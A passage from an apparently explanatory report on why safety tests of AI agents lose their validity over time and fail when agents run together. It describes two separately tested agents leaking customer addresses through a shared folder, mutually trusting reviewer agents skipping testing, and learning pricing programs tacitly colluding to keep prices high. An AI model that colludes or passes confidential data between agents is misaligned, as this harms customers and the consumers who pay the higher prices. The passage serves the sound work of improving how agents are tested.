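These figures measure capability, not how long a guarantee stays valid. The complaints agent's limit of €2,000 a day still holds if its model becomes ten times as capable. But an argument that a model is harmless because it can't complete a week-long intrusion may fail within months if the developer keeps improving the model.

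A frozen model can be affected too, because its opponents may start using newer models. Suppose a company's defences rely on the assumption that an attack takes a skilled person a week, so few people will bother. When an AI agent can do the same work cheaply, many more people can try. In the drift bound for a changing public, the share f of people who switch could then rise quickly, even though the company's system and its proof haven't changed.

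A safety argument also needs a lower success threshold than the 50 per cent used for the published horizon. A model that completes a harmful task only one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of completing it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A developer who wants to show that a model is too weak to do harm therefore needs to find the task length at which success becomes very rare, which is much longer than the published horizon.

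### Agents that developers test separately

Companies increasingly run several agents together, and an agent that passes every test alone may be unsafe in a group. Suppose the delivery company has one agent that can read customers' records but can't send anything outside the company, and another that emails newsletters but can't read the records. Neither can leak an address when tested separately, but then the company gives them a shared folder. The first agent leaves a note there with the addresses of customers who complained, and the second copies it into a newsletter.

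Neither agent has broken a rule, but the second was tested on the assumption that nothing confidential would reach it. Review between agents can fail in the same way. If a programming agent relies on a reviewer to find its mistakes, and the reviewer assumes the programmer has already tested the code, neither agent tests it.

Learning can produce a joint failure even without a shared folder. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs didn't communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others responded with a price war, then gradually returned to high prices. A test of one program against competitors with fixed prices could not have revealed this, because such competitors never respond to a price cut.

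Two 2026 reviews of research on AI agents find that tests rarely cover such problems. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with how agents behave in their tasks, and only 14 with whether the evidence stays valid over time, as memories build up, software changes and people change how they work. Research on groups of agents relied mainly on benchmarks, which are also snapshots.

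These counts show where researchers have worked, not how good their results are. One person screened the papers, and only one database search used special terms such as "drift", so the review may have missed some relevant work. Even if it missed half of the papers on validity over time, that group would still be small.

Syed and colleagues describe a gap between measures of capability and measures of trust. Popular benchmarks test whether an agent can repair software or navigate websites, but they don't by themselves show whether it can resist an attacker or keep to its purpose during a long task. The review proposes a six-phase process from specification to monitoring, with a decision point in each phase, but nobody has yet tested it in practice.

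Syed and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict how agents will behave together from the properties of each one. This is too pessimistic for the shared folder, where anyone who compared the two agents' permissions could have foreseen the leak. It better describes the price war, which arose from learning.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Each update to an agent affects 19 pairs and 171 groups of three, so if the company updates every agent once a month, the company would have to run 380 tests of pairs and 3,420 tests of groups of three each month.

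Contracts reduce this work considerably. The company could require that nothing in the shared folder contains customer data and have separate software check every file. Each updated agent then needs only one check, against its own contract, for a total of 20 a month. This depends on knowing every channel through which the agents can affect each other. A shared folder is easy to identify, but agents on the open internet can also influence one another through the web pages they edit, the reviews they write and the prices they set.
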